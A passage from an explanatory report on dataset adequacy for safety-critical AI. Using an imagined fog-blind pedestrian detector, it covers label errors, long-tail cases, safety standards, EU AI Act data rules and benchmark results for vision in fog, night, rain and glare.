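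Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method that groups images the network represents similarly and looks for groups with many errors. For collapsed lung, 84% of the images in the low-error group had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error group. On X-rays of bones and joints, the method barely separated the subgroups they already knew about.

Recent work has not solved the problem of finding the groups on which a model fails. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that, for medical models, these groups do not always match the information hospitals record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why automatic grouping can also fail. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the label, such as small differences in how machines produce an image. If those differences cause the errors,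 the network's representation may no longer contain enough information to group the images by them.

For the pedestrian detector, the company might record whether each image shows fog but not how thick it is. If the detector works in thin mist but fails in dense fog, a single score for "fog" averages the two results.

### Wrong labels in the test set

A test set with enough images of every condition can still give the wrong result if the labels used as correct answers are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Software first flagged labels that disagreed with a model's confident predictions. Five people then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five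 agreed with it.

On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. In ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the labels that the software did not flag.

Correcting the errors did not change the ranking of models. But larger models were more likely to reproduce the systematic mistakes in the labels, and so to get credit for wrong answers. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet were six percentage points higher, the small ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, although ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original ones. A company that labels its own data less carefully than a famous benchmark could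 therefore pick the worse model.

Missing labels could also make the pedestrian detector's test scores misleading. Suppose the test images contain 100 people who appear only faintly in fog, and labellers overlooked 60 of them, just as they overlooked such people in the training set. The test would record only 40 misses for a detector that finds none of the 100, but 60 false alarms for one that finds them all, because the test counts every unlabelled person as empty road. The company would have to check a sample of the labels by hand to discover the problem.

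### The long tail

The company could name and film the missing conditions discussed so far, but many dangerous situations are each so rare that no realistic collection contains them all. Koopman describes these situations as a long tail in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Each kind is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that together they matter.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It then meets an unusual situation about every 1,000 miles. If the company collects data over a million miles, it will record only about 950 of the kinds, so its customers will still meet a situation missing from the data about once every 1,100 miles.

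Some of these situations involve only familiar objects. Koopman compares a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a portable one. A car should treat the two differently, even though both involve a person, a pole and a stop sign, which appear in any reasonable training set. Training data can also lack situations that are not rare on the road. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

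This broad meaning of "edge case" matters because a test programme made up only of strange situations would miss much of the risk. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The paper recommends testing basic driving competence as well as extreme events.

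### Demonstrating safety by driving

Developers could avoid choosing situations altogether by driving until the car has met enough of them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far that would be. They used the formula that gives 299 images, with miles in place of images:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

C is the required confidence and R is the probability of driving a mile without a failure. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous fleet does no worse, it would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The distances are much shorter for injuries and crashes, which happen more often:

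| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no events during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reached 100 million autonomous miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). At that pace it would have passed 275 million in the summer of 2026, so the shortest of the three distances for deaths is now within reach.

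But most of that distance came after the cars had begun carrying passengers, while Kalra and Paddock asked what a maker could show before release. Waymo's miles also come from only a few places. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) divides the total through 2025 among San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, none of which regularly gets snow. It also counts three software versions in the crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026. The formula assumes one system with a constant failure rate, so miles driven by an older version are weaker evidence about a newer one.

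### Simulation and targeted scenarios

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with simulation and chosen scenarios, which let testers concentrate on dangerous moments instead of recording thousands of uneventful miles.

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tested an AI agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks, using a method that chose each trial based on earlier results and the seriousness of a possible failure. With 50 trials, the method found 86% of the failures that a perfect choice of trials would have found, weighted by seriousness. Spreading the trials evenly found 25%. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model, but the method does not depend on which model developers test. However, it can only choose among the 70 tasks on the list, so its results depend on what the list includes.

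Simulated traffic can go beyond a fixed list. Liu and colleagues let other simulated cars behave dangerously more often than real ones, then correct for this with a technique called importance sampling:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ crash_i × P(x_i) / Q(x_i)

Here crash_i is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(x_i) is the probability of that run's traffic on real roads, and Q(x_i) is its probability in the simulator. If the simulator makes a dangerous manoeuvre 1,000 times as common, each crash caused by that manoeuvre counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased as long as P describes real traffic correctly.

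In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same group used this method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. From about 3,500 simulated laps, they estimated one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The simulation also revealed a fault that nobody had listed. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the problem after hearing about it. Because Autoware crashed so often, ordinary simulated driving would also have exposed its poor record quickly, so the experiment does not show how much testing a nearly safe car would need.

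The simulator also contained only what its builders put into it. They restricted the tests to daytime in sunny or cloudy weather, and they gave Autoware the exact position of every car and pedestrian instead of making it find them in camera images. A pedestrian detector that fails in fog would have passed. To catch that failure, the builders would have had to think of fog, add it to the simulator and make it realistic enough to cause the same mistakes as real fog.

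## What hazard analysis and approval rules ask about training data

Testers look for failures in fog only if fog is on their list of conditions to test. For a car, that list should come from a hazard analysis, which engineers begin before they build the system. Carmakers generally follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, whose current edition dates from 2018.

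### A hazard analysis of the pedestrian detector

For the imaginary detector, the analysis might go like this:

| Step | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What could the system do wrong? | Fail to brake for a pedestrian |
| Situation | Where would that matter? | On a road in fog, at 60 km/h |
| Severity | How bad are the likely injuries? | Possibly fatal (S3, the highest class) |
| Exposure | How often is the car in this situation? | Fog makes up 3% of driving (E3, for 1% to 10% of driving time) |
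| Controllability | Can people still avoid the harm? | Fewer than 90% of drivers could, because they also see the pedestrian late (C3, the highest class) |
| Integrity level | How strict must development be? | ASIL C, the second-strictest of four levels |
| Safety goal | What must the car do? | Brake for any pedestrian in its path |

ISO 26262 uses a table to assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) to each combination of severity, exposure and controllability classes. Adding the three class numbers gives the same result: 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

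The ratings involve judgment. An analyst who counted only the time with both fog and a pedestrian ahead might choose E2, which would lower the level to B. Rare conditions therefore tend to get weaker requirements, and they also tend to have the fewest training images. Engineers can limit this effect by merging similar hazards into one safety goal and assigning it the strictest level among them, but the merged goal, "brake for any pedestrian", no longer mentions fog.

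Engineers then divide the goal into requirements for each part of the system. Suppose the detector must miss at most 1.5% of pedestrians, the company's release limit. It missed 1.06% in the company's test, so it meets the requirement according to that test.

The engineers also look for faults that could defeat the safety goal. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list every part, the ways it can fail and what would follow. In a fault tree, they start from the accident and work back to its possible causes. For the imaginary car, they would identify faults such as a cracked lens, a corrupted memory cell and a stuck brake valve. They can estimate how often such parts fail. At ASIL C, the target for random hardware failures that defeat the goal is fewer than one every ten million hours.

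The detector misses 30% of the pedestrians even though there is no fog, the lens is clean, and the memory is intact. The network computes exactly the function that training gave it. The brakes work too, but they get no command when the detector misses a pedestrian. The engineers therefore have no broken part to enter in the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that such methods do not suit AI because they assume that parts fail at random. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same cause produces the same failure until someone changes the design. A gap in the training data is much more like a software fault than a random part failure such as a cracked lens.

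ISO 26262 covers systematic faults, so the engineers could try to record the missing fog images as one. But under the definition Khlaaf uses, a system fails when it cannot perform a required function within specified limits. The company's test shows no failure if a 1.5% limit applies to all weather combined, but the same detector fails badly if that limit applies to fog alone. The analysis therefore catches the data gap only if someone has already written a separate requirement for fog.

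### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as fog, that expose a weakness. They classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown.

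The fog problem can be analyzed this way. Once the company has measured the detector's performance in fog separately, it can collect more images, add a sensor or exclude fog from the operational design domain. SMIRK's developers, who worked with this standard, excluded fog. But a triggering condition that nobody has thought of stays in the unknown group, and the main way to find it is to test in more varied conditions.

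Sahu and Carlan (2024) write in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that ISO 21448 and similar guidelines require datasets to approximate the real world well but give no practical guidance on collecting them. They add that there is no generally accepted definition of adequate test data for a learned component.

Sahu and Carlan base their own proposal on software testing, where a good test is one that can reveal a defect. Engineers choose a measure of data quality, add examples until the dataset reaches a target on that measure, and check that the system scores worse on the enlarged set. They then repeat this with another measure. In trials on stop signs and railway tracks, performance did fall, so the added examples were harder. But engineers cannot tell from a falling score when they have added enough examples. Sahu and Carlan also leave the choice of measures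 to later work, observing that developers use the ones they have tools for or know best.

One of these measures, k-projection coverage, checks whether a dataset includes each combination of k conditions. A dataset can easily meet this target without containing enough examples. With five kinds of weather, four of light and three of road, and k set to 2, there are 47 possible pairs, such as fog at dusk or rain on a motorway. Twenty well-chosen images can include all of them, so a dataset could have full coverage with as few as four images of fog. The measure can also suggest odd additions. Sahu and Carlan give the example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow, and advise engineers to filter suggestions by how likely they are in real life.

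### Standards for learned components

Three other documents deal with machine learning directly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the two road-vehicle standards to AI. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars, so it would not normally apply to the imaginary company's braking aid. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides developers in building a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) for a learned component. SMIRK's published safety argument follows AMLAS.

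| Document | What it requires of datasets | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Nothing specific to training data | Whether a data gap is a fault |
| ISO 21448 | Data that approximate real conditions | How to collect them, and how close is close enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, checks and upkeep for each dataset throughout its life | Which properties matter for a given function, and their target values |
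| UL 4600 | An argument, with evidence, that the data are suitable for the operational design domain | How much evidence is enough |
| AMLAS | Written requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and a verification set kept from the developers | The numbers in those requirements, and whether the argument is convincing |

Under AMLAS, the company would have to write down which conditions its images must include and how it will balance them. Since its stated domain includes fog, a reviewer could ask how many foggy images it has and why that is enough. For the test set, the company could answer with statistics, such as the 299 images without a miss that rule out a miss rate above 1%. There is no such formula for the training set. Alloula and colleagues found that the benefit of more examples from a group depends on how the model represents that group, so the company would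 have to train the detector and measure the result.

All of this depends on a stated domain. Khlaaf argues that without one, general-purpose models that handle text and images have too many possible uses and risks for their safety to be evaluated. She proposes defining operational design domains for AI systems generally, as carmakers do for automated driving. A general chatbot's training data can't be representative until someone says what they should represent. A hospital that uses the chatbot only to summarise discharge letters can say this, though it probably can't inspect the data.

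### Approval of cars and medical devices

The standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. Vehicle law mainly covers how the finished car performs, and regulators may never see the training data.

**American cars.** Under section 30115 of title 49 of the US Code, makers certify their own vehicles, but may not issue a certificate if, exercising reasonable care, they have reason to know it is false or misleading in a material respect. The certificate covers only the federal safety standards that apply to the vehicle. In 2024 NHTSA issued a standard for automatic emergency braking, Standard No. 127, which originally gave most makers until September 2029 to comply. It includes pedestrian tests in daylight and darkness, but testers may not run them when fog affects visibility. A car with the imaginary detector could therefore pass every test in the standard and still miss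 30% of pedestrians in fog.

**European cars.** Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Unlike in the United States, an outsider checks the test results. UN Regulation No. 152 sets the emergency-braking tests, but the pedestrian tests take place in good light, with at least 2,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day. For fully automated vehicles, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 also requires the authority to assess the maker's safety concept and safety management. The authority can use this assessment to ask about training data, but the regulation gives no figure for how much is enough.

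In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA can ask for performance data, but equivalence is a comparison with an earlier product. If both makers tested their chest X-ray models in similar hospitals, the comparison provides little evidence of how either model would perform in a different kind of hospital.

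Since the end of 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a plan for later changes along with the device, so the maker can make those changes without a new application. The agency's December 2024 guidance recommends that the plan describe each intended change, assess its risks, and explain how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. A maker with such a plan could add images from new hospitals to its training data much sooner. The plan doesn't cover unforeseen changes, which may include the one needed after an unexpected failure.

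The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation and evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*). The AI Act will add requirements for training data.

### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike most approval rules, Article 10 of the EU AI Act regulates datasets directly. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, covers training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. They must also be, "to the best extent possible", complete and "free of errors". A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu applies these requirements to the labels as well.

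Several of its provisions correspond to defects already described. Providers (those who develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market) must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Under this rule, the developers of the American health-care algorithm would have had to write down that they were using cost as a proxy for need. Providers must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, which is relevant to both the region's fog and a new hospital's scanners. They must also identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

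Article 10 applies to test data as well as training data, which is especially important here because fog makes up 0.2% of both the company's test set and its training set. Comparing only those two sets would not reveal the shortage of fog. Article 10 requires the company to compare both with the intended setting, where the figure is 3%.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and their instructions to declare the accuracy level and the measures used. Hacker and colleagues object that accuracy can be misleading. If only 1% of patients are ill, a system that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate. They suggest measures suited to the task, such as how many real cases a medical system finds and how often it raises a false alarm. Even a suitable measure can hide poor performance in some conditions. If the imaginary detector came under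 Article 15, the company could declare its overall miss rate of 1.06% without reporting the miss rate in fog.

Neither article applies directly to cars. Annex I of the Act lists existing product laws in two sections. Products under Section A, such as medical devices, must meet the Act's own requirements if they count as high-risk. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, lawmakers are to write corresponding requirements into each sector's rules. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment and credit scoring.

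The EU postponed most of these duties in 2026, shortly before the first were due to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The timetable is now:

| System | How the data requirements apply | From |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Directly | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
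| High-risk medical devices and other Section A products | Directly, as part of the product's usual assessment | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
| Machinery, which the amendment moved to Section B | Through new requirements in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | Through future vehicle rules | No fixed date |

The requirements for Section A products may still shrink. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply in those cases.

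Systems already on sale get a further exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It's not obvious whether retraining on better data would count as a significant change. If it does, a provider that repairs a gap in its data will lose an exemption it could have kept by leaving the gap alone.

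### The unfinished dataset standard

Article 10 gives no numbers. Those are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The dataset standard, prEN 18284, is meant to define ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a presentation by the working group's convenor, contains a June 2025 outline that includes a part on the "semantic independence" of test data. The phrase suggests that test examples should differ from training examples in content and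 not only be separate files, which would rule out testing on video frames next to those used in training.

Davenport was still asking for help with dataset governance and measures of bias. The group had decided not to standardise the rule on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, partly because it had no good way to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

The work then fell behind. In October 2025 the two standards bodies involved decided to let AI standards skip the final formal vote if the public consultation has a positive outcome (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They then leave any comments from the consultation for the next version. If a reviewer noticed that the dataset standard overlooked rare conditions, the first version could still be published uncorrected. The law firm CMS reports that supporters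 think the shortcut balances urgency with transparency, while critics think it weakens consensus.

In February 2026, the drafters of the dataset standard were aiming to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before any public consultation, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. In August, the *Artificial Intelligence* page of DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as a project with a planned number. The related standard on quality management failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments, but it was finished before the dataset standard. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That standard covers how a provider organises its work, so it does not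 specify how much data recorded in fog a dataset needs.

On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The delay also affects whether manufacturers need an outside assessor. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, makers of high-risk AI products can do this only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data. Without such standards or specifications, these manufacturers will need an outside assessor from August 2028. Once they exist, some manufacturers will be able to assess their own datasets.

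### Can anyone test whether data are "sufficiently representative"?

The European Commission's 2021 proposal required datasets to be representative, free of errors and complete. Critics objected that no real dataset could meet this standard, and lawmakers added qualifications. The Commission's plain-language summary of Article 10 still omits them and describes the data as "representative, and free of errors", although the Commission notes that such summaries are not legally binding.

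The qualified wording is easier to meet but harder to test. Some violations would be obvious to anyone with both figures, such as fog making up 3% of what the cameras film but only 0.2% of the data. But matching the proportions may not be enough. A test set of 10,000 images with 3% fog has 300 foggy images, just over the 299 needed to rule out miss rates above 1%. If one in thirty of those shows dense fog, the test set represents the road accurately but has only ten dense-fog images, and even a perfect score on them would rule out only miss rates above 26%.

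"Free of errors" has a similar problem. Suppose each of the million training images shows one pedestrian, and the pedestrians in the 2,000 foggy images are all faint. If labellers overlook 60% of these, 1,200 labels are missing, or 0.12% of all labels. That is lower than the error rate in any of the ten well-known datasets that Northcutt and colleagues checked. An assessor who looked only at the overall rate would find the labelling excellent, but the detector would learn to ignore faint pedestrians.

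Both requirements are therefore testable once someone has chosen the slices and set a limit for each. The Act leaves those choices to providers and to the unfinished standard. Someone must also judge how much spending "to the best extent possible" requires, since a company can nearly always pay for another round of labelling.

Hacker and colleagues proposed several changes to Article 10, including separating data quality from discrimination law, which often does not apply when a company is only compiling training data. They also wanted developers to be allowed to use sensitive personal data to correct bias in any AI system, and to start before the high-risk rules apply. The 2026 amendment largely allows this, under strict conditions. Their study, supported by the German AI Association, an industry body, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil-society groups, but the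 proposals also reflect their own judgment.

Their most far-reaching proposal is to judge results more than datasets. A provider could correct bias during training or by adjusting the system's outputs, as long as it showed that the correction worked. At a minimum, they would let a provider defend an unbalanced dataset by showing that it had dealt with the imbalance later. This has good technical support, since rebalancing a dataset does not always help and reweighting can work without new data.

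Others want lighter requirements. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". A representative of the software company SAP told Hacker and colleagues that the law cannot predict every use and that regulators should trust manufacturers because their business depends on reliable technology.

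Civil-society groups replied in the same study that "simplification" is often a cover for weakening protection. They were defending the Act as a whole rather than the wording of Article 10. The European Union argues more specifically in the 2026 amendment that the Act deals with risks particular to AI, including bias and poor robustness, and so complements existing product law without duplicating it.

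The imaginary company's experience supports keeping some duty on data. The company has strong commercial reasons to want a reliable detector, and its detector passed its own test. A rule based only on results would have accepted the same test. Even a results-based rule would need requirements for the test data, because a provider can't show that a correction works in fog without enough correctly labelled foggy images.

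## Vision systems in fog, glare, rain and darkness under controlled tests

The imaginary company could have tested its detector in fog by running it on photographs taken in bad weather or by driving a finished car at a dummy on a test track. With photographs, researchers can retrain a detector and see what changes. A track test covers the whole car, including the brakes, but outsiders can't retrain its software.

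### What each condition does to an image

Fog droplets scatter light. Part of the light from a pedestrian never reaches the camera, and scattered light from everywhere else takes its place. Koschmieder's model describes the result at each point of the image:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

I is the brightness the camera receives, J the brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog itself, d the distance and β the density of the fog. In clear air, a pedestrian's coat might differ from the wall behind her by 50 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. In fog where drivers can see about 150 metres (β = 0.02 per metre), that difference shrinks to 18 levels at 50 metres and 7 at 100 metres. At 300 metres it is about a tenth of a level, too small to record.

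Glare erases differences between the brightest parts of an image. A pixel at level 255 can't record anything brighter, so a low sun can turn a person's outline and the sky around it into the same white patch. Stray light inside the lens also washes out darker parts of the image.

A raindrop on the lens or windscreen bends light into the wrong part of the image. Rain and snow also change the scene itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, note that a wet pavement is easy to confuse with the road, and a snow-covered pavement with open ground.

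Camera images are noisier in darkness because each pixel collects fewer photons. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N on average, the count varies by about √N. The noise is 1% with 10,000 photons and 10% with 100, which is enough to hide a coat that is 10% brighter than the road. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the picture, since a car at 108 km/h moves a metre in a thirtieth of a second.

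### Why a clear-weather detector fails

A detector trained on clear images learns to give a high score to the edges and textures of a person. Fog weakens these edges, and at night noise adds false ones. The score can then fall below the detection threshold even when a human could still see the person.

The detector may also be confidently wrong. A network that chooses between "person" and "no person" typically computes a number for each, a and b, and reports

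confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

In a two-class softmax classifier, a raw score 3 points above the other gives 95% confidence, whether or not the image resembles the training data. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs therefore needs a signal other than this confidence.

Confidence is more misleading in some detectors than in others. Mahin and colleagues compared their five detectors' confidence with how often the detections were right. For DETR, a transformer, the average mismatch was 44 percentage points in clear weather and 58 at night. For three detectors of the YOLO family, it was about 2 points or less in every condition. But this measure counts only the objects a detector reports. One of the three, YOLO11m, missed 64% of the labelled people at night, and those misses did not affect its average mismatch.

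### From synthetic fog to real bad weather

Foggy photographs are hard to collect and label, so Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added computed fog to clear street scenes from the Cityscapes collection. The resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, has 20,550 images. Models trained on these images performed better on 101 real foggy photographs. Using software to remove haze from images added little improvement.

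In a 2023 study listed by Taylor and colleagues, a detector trained on clear images had a precision score of 23.4 out of 100 in synthetic fog. Extra training on unlabelled foggy images raised it to 42.3, close to the 45.6 of a reference detector trained with the labels. Gains in real fog can be smaller. On 33 of the real photographs, training on synthetic fog raised the score for cars from 30.5 to 35.3.

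Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, who created Foggy Cityscapes, later collected images of real bad weather for *ACDC* (2021). The dataset has 4,006 images of Swiss roads, split about equally between fog, night, rain and snow, each paired with a photograph of the same scene on a clear day. The task is to identify what every pixel shows. Labelling one image took 3.3 hours on average. The score for each class of object is the area that both the prediction and the label assign to it, divided by the area that either assigns to it. The overall score is the average over 19 classes, out of 100.

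HRNet, then a leading network, scored 80.4 on clear Cityscapes images after training on Cityscapes. The same trained network scored 35.3 on ACDC overall and 20.6 on its night images.

Corruption tests damage ordinary images artificially, so researchers can vary one fault at a time. In *Instant Video Models* (2025), a standard network scored 5.1 on driving video with random pixel noise and 6.0 on video with patches missing. Adapters trained on damaged video raised these scores to 39.9 and 40.5. Warping the picture barely affected the network, which scored 37.7 without adapters and 40.3 with them. These faults are cruder than weather, so a network that handles them may still fail in fog.

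### Results from 2026

Large pretrained vision models have since narrowed the gap. In 2021, the best fully unsupervised method that Sakaridis and colleagues tested, which used ACDC's images without their labels, scored 45.7. Li and colleagues also used no ACDC labels and reached 75.7, about what HRNet achieved with them, by building on DINOv3, a model pretrained on web images. Li and colleagues suspect that their method still helps less in severe darkness, where sky and vegetation are hard to tell apart.

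*The Constant Eye* (2026) suggests why such models cope better. In its experiments, changing the appearance of a driving scene left the layout intact in DINOv3's internal features but reduced those of an older network to noise.

Detectors without this kind of help still score much lower at night. Averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people, the scores of Mahin and colleagues' detectors fell by 0% to 3% in fog, 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and 50% to 63% at night. The clear images came from an American dataset and the others from ACDC, so part of each change may reflect different roads and cameras. The night average also includes truck scores, which fell by 73% to 91% but were based on only 22 trucks.

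Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) also tested larger models in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*. They labelled 750 images from 25 combinations of route, weather and light. On a stricter precision score, YOLOv8, a detector small enough to run in a car, averaged 34.2 in the adverse conditions. Two much larger models, Co-DETR and SAM3, averaged 53.2 and 56.1. On an unlit highway, the three scored 12.9, 25.6 and 26.8.

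Each combination had only 30 images, so small differences in score mean little. SAM3 scored higher on a foggy campus (68.9) than on the same campus in good light (49.6), presumably because the scenes differed. The sharp drop on the unlit highway is more convincing because all three models scored lowest there.

### What more data can recover

The cleanest evidence on retraining comes from ACDC:

| | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
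|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet trained on clear images | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| HRNet trained on ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| Points another network, DeepLabv3+, lost in illegible regions | 4.4 | 7.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

The first HRNet scored 80.4 on clear images and 45.1 points lower in bad conditions. Training on 1,600 ACDC images recovered 39.7 of those points, or 88%. At night, it recovered 75% of the loss. A copy trained on both collections scored 74.8 on ACDC and 81.2 on Cityscapes, so adding the new data did not make the network worse in clear weather.

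Images of the right weather account for only part of this gain. Cityscapes and ACDC also differ in their cameras and streets. In fog, DeepLabv3+ scored 45.7 after training on Cityscapes, 68.7 after training on ACDC's foggy images, and 65.2 after training on its rainy ones. Training without foggy images therefore produced 19.5 of the 23 points gained. Rainy images may teach a network to cope with low contrast, or the gain may come from learning ACDC's camera and roads. Rainy images were a weaker substitute at night, when they raised the score from 25.0 to 46.0, while night images raised it to 59.2.

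Gohari and colleagues retrained YOLOv8 on images that SAM3 had labelled automatically, which raised its average score from 34.2 to 50.2. The score rose by 28.7 points in highway fog and by 32.7 points on residential streets in direct sunlight (from 27.0 to 59.7). Much of the loss in glare could therefore be recovered. But the new training images came from the same recordings as the test images, sampled at two frames a second, so some were probably near-copies of test scenes. YOLOv8 had earlier been trained on general photographs, so it was also adapting to this car's cameras for the first time. SAM3 failed to detect many objects on the unlit highway, which left them unlabelled.

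More images alone don't always make a vision model more robust. *LiDAR-Anchored Collaborative Distillation for Robust 2D Representations* (2026) reports that further training on driving images made DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, only slightly more robust. Guiding the training with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, worked better at night, in rain and in artificial fog. The camera images evidently held information that the usual training had not extracted.

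### What no data can recover

Suppose the camera records the same image x whether or not a pedestrian is there:

p(x | pedestrian) = p(x | empty road)

No detector can then do better than guess based on how common pedestrians are, no matter how many images it was trained on. This applies to both the coat at 300 metres in fog and the outline lost in a white patch of glare.

ACDC offers a rough measure of how much illegible regions of an image affect a model's score. Annotators first labelled each bad-weather image on its own, then used the clear-day photograph and the original video to fill in or correct what they had been unable to read. Sakaridis and colleagues marked those regions as illegible and rescored DeepLabv3+ as if it had identified exactly those regions. The improvement, shown in the bottom row of the table, was about 8 points at night but only 1.5 in rain or snow.

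The networks could not identify those regions on their own. When the researchers used DeepLabv3+'s confidence to decide where it should abstain, its score on the whole test set fell from 70.0 to 67.8.

Human eyesight is only an approximate limit on what a network can detect. By averaging over many pixels, a network can detect a difference of two or three brightness levels that an annotator would miss. The annotators also had the video, so a system that combines frames could recover some of the information missing from a single image. The rest of the gap to clear-weather performance is not necessarily a data problem, since some bad-weather scenes may be harder for these networks to learn.

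Another sensor can supply information that the camera did not receive. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost unaffected. However, radar images are coarse, and a pedestrian can look like a post. Lidar emits its own light, so it works in darkness, but fog scatters its pulses much as it scatters visible light.

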